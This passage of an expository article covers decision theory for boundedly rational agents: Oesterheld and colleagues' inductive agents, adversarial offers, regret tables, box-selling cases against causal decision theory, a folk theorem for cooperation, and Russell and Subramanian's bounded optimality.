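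In the second example, which Oesterheld and colleagues call the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the sure option always pays 0.50. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure option on this same problem, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always took the better option would contradict itself. If it knew it would take the sure option, the risky one would be worth 1, so it would take the risky one instead. If it knew it would take the risky option, it would be worth 0, so the agent would take the sure one.

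A boundedly rational inductive agent avoids the contradiction by learning from the rewards it receives. A hypothesis that predicts a reward of 0.50 for the sure option is always correct, so the agent's average reward must be 0.50. The risky option gives no reward whenever the agent takes it. The agent therefore learns to take the sure option in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

### Why low regret is the wrong goal

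Another common standard for learning agents is low average regret, where regret is again the shortfall from always taking the best single option. In the adversarial offer, no agent can keep average regret low without randomizing, because the risky option counts as worth 1 in every round where the agent takes the sure one.

| Share of rounds with the sure option | Average reward | Average value of the sure option | Average value of the risky option | Regret |
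|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Regret is lowest when the agent takes each option half the time, but this halves its reward. The agent can remove the regret by choosing at random. If it tosses a fair coin and the offer depends on a separate toss by a copy of its program, each option is worth 0.50 on average, which is also the agent's average reward.

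Oesterheld and colleagues accept that most artificial agents could randomize in practice, since an opponent would have to know the machine's exact state to predict them. But they do not want a theory of rational choice to depend on this. They also show that minimizing regret can mean minimizing reward. Their example adapts Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects a person to take that box alone and leave another containing $1,000. In their version, the agent takes option 1 with probability *p*, option 1 pays 0.25 + *p*/2, and option 2 pays *p*/4 more.

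| Probability of option 1 | Average reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent that minimizes regret always takes option 2 and earns the lowest reward in the table.

### What the agent can count on

The reasoning about the sure option also applies whenever some option in each round is sure to give a reward of at least *L*, which may vary between rounds, and an efficient program can identify that option and compute *L*. In the long run, the agent's average reward is then at least the average of *L*. So if the agent can always refuse a deal without loss, it will lose nothing on average to people who offer it bad deals.

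A similar theorem covers options with random payoffs, including payoffs that only look random. The agent learns to earn at least their average value, provided that no program with as much computing time as the agent can pick out rounds with a different average. The theorem needs this condition because the agent chooses when to run tests. If the payoffs were digits of pi and the agent could predict them, it might test the hypothesis that recommends these options only in rounds where the digit was 0, and the tests would then show payoffs below the average.

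The protection against bad deals limits only the average loss, not the total. In the adversarial offer, some hypothesis always promises 1 for the risky option. An agent that keeps rejecting this hypothesis must keep testing it, and each test costs 50 cents compared with the sure option. In the auction with the first set of allowances, if hypothesis number 1 always recommends the sure option and promises 50 cents, fewer than 50 such tests occur in the first million rounds. But the tests never stop, so someone who collected the 50 cents each time would make unlimited money at no risk. A trader who did this to a logical inductor would be exploiting it.

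### Selling boxes to causal decision theorists

Some agents lose an amount per round that does not shrink toward zero. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two closed boxes for $1 each. A buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Any box he buys therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3 and is worth 75 cents on average.

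The buyer follows causal decision theory, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, evaluates an act by its consequences and ignores what the act is merely evidence for. His choice can't change what the boxes already contain, and at least one must be full, since the seller predicted at most one purchase. Before taking his own choice into account, he must therefore give at least one box a 50% or better chance of being full. That box seems worth $1.50 or more, so he buys a box and loses 25 cents on average.

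Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an offer that makes the loss certain. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer foresees that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have refused both offers and lost nothing. If such offers kept coming, a boundedly rational inductive agent would learn to refuse nearly all of them.

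The seller needs very little accuracy, which answers a defender of causal decision theory who might say that nobody can predict a buyer well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still values one box at $1.05 or more, while the one he picks is worth 94.5 cents on average. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends causal decision theory but argues that moderately accurate predictors for Newcomb's problem can be built with present technology. He thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts, so people couldn't tell whether they were the simulation. He argues that, under causal decision theory, they should then take one box.

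In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that causal decision theory recommends buying a box. The version he prefers recommends an option only if it still looks best at the moment of choice. Once the buyer leans towards one box, the other looks better, so he should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, he picks a full box at least half the time and makes an average profit of at least 50 cents, which is better than declining. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. Declining then seems better to Schwarz than buying, though he can understand the view that rationality gives no answer.

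This reply works for a buyer who is unpredictable, but not for a program that makes no random choices and whose code the seller has read. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that a seller who can see a buyer toss a coin could respond by emptying the boxes. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a version in which the seller foresees each action with a probability equal to the fourth power of the buyer's probability of taking it. If the seller foresees the purchase of one box, it fills the other. If it foresees that the buyer will decline, it fills a box at random, and if it fails to foresee any action, it leaves both empty. A buyer who always buys and picks a box by a fair coin toss loses about 81 cents each time. The best policy is to buy a box only about one time in 20, which gains an average of about 1 cent per offer.

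Other replies change the theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a buyer could consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the worst of them. Box 1 is probably empty under one distribution and box 2 under another, so he declines both. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more under every distribution. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, defends risk-averse causal decision theorists in similar cases. For instance, if a buyer treats a 50% chance of winning $3 as if it were a 25% chance, he values a box at only 75 cents. But this kind of risk aversion may not keep a buyer from buying if he starts out nearly sure that one particular box is full.

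Losing money may also not show that a person is irrational. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow describes a related case in which causal decision theory leads to exploitable behaviour and long-run poverty, but urges caution about drawing conclusions from it. As Schwarz presents the case, a person takes one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next. A predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the person to end up with, $100 in the next one, and a $100 debt in the third. Whether or not the person expects to swap, the next box seems worth $100 more, so a causal decision theorist always pays the $60 and usually ends up with an empty box. Gallow compares the person's earlier and later selves to separate people whose individually rational choices harm the group. Schwarz objects that both selves want the same total payoff, and argues instead that the predictor gives causal decision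 theorists worse boxes.

### When two agents meet

Two boundedly rational inductive agents playing a game against each other can settle on many different outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player gets 60 cents if both cooperate and 20 cents if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $1 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so low-regret learners end up defecting. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem under which two of their agents can learn to cooperate in nearly every round.

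The most a player can guarantee here with a single fixed action is 20 cents. By the theorem, for any pattern of play that gives each player more than this on average, some pair of agents comes arbitrarily close to that pattern. Conversely, no agent averages less than that guarantee.

In the proof, the agents cooperate in most rounds and estimate their rewards at, say, 55 cents. They test hypotheses that predict higher rewards in only a small share of rounds, and the other agent defects in those rounds. When an agent tests a hypothesis that predicts 90 cents for defecting, it therefore earns only 20, and the hypothesis's record justifies rejecting it. The agents never learn that defecting against a cooperator pays $1. In ordinary folk theorems for repeated games, by contrast, players cooperate because they care about future rounds.

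The theorem also permits unattractive outcomes. One player could defect in 60% of rounds while the other always cooperates, so that the first averages 84 cents a round and the second 24. In rock-paper-scissors, a fixed throw could lose every round, so the theorem allows an agent to settle into losing nine rounds out of ten. The theorem shows what is possible for agents with coordinated tests and does not predict how two separately designed agents will behave.

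### Current rewards and coherence

Under this theory, an agent considers only the reward in the current round. If planting seeds costs 10 cents today and brings in $1 next month, the agent has no reason to plant them. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a different auction, in which hypotheses bid for combinations of decisions, could optimize across rounds, but they do not develop the idea.

The agent's estimates also don't have to fit together the way a logical inductor's prices do. It estimates only the reward for the option it takes, and the theory doesn't require it to assign probabilities to related claims. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could add coherence. They conjecture that one of their agents could be built from a logical inductor combined with randomized choices. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh mention market-based agents as a reason to want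 better markets in mathematical claims, but their own market sets prices and does not choose actions.

### Designing the best program instead

Another way to judge a bounded agent is to ask whether a different program on the same machine would do better in the same environment. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian call a program bounded-optimal if no other program would. Older standards require the best action even if finding it takes too long, so a chess program could meet one of them by finding the right move 10⁵⁰ times too late. Choosing the best sequence of calculations for each decision doesn't solve the problem, because that choice also takes time and is often harder than the original decision.

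Bounded optimality accounts for the stakes and for finite time. A designer who includes a rare but critical decision in the environment, such as the failing reactor decision, will choose a program that handles it well. But the designer must know the environment the program will face, and finding the best program is generally hard. Russell and Subramanian construct such programs for a simple class of machines, using automated mail sorting as an example. Oesterheld and colleagues' auction works for any sequence of decisions, but it behaves well only in the long run.

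The adversarial offer is also easy to resolve from the designer's view. A program that takes the sure option earns 0.50 and one that takes the risky option earns nothing, so the designer writes the first. However, Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the designer may face the same paradoxes. If the risky option paid 1 exactly when someone predicted that the designer would write the first program, a logically omniscient designer would be in the same position as the omniscient agent.
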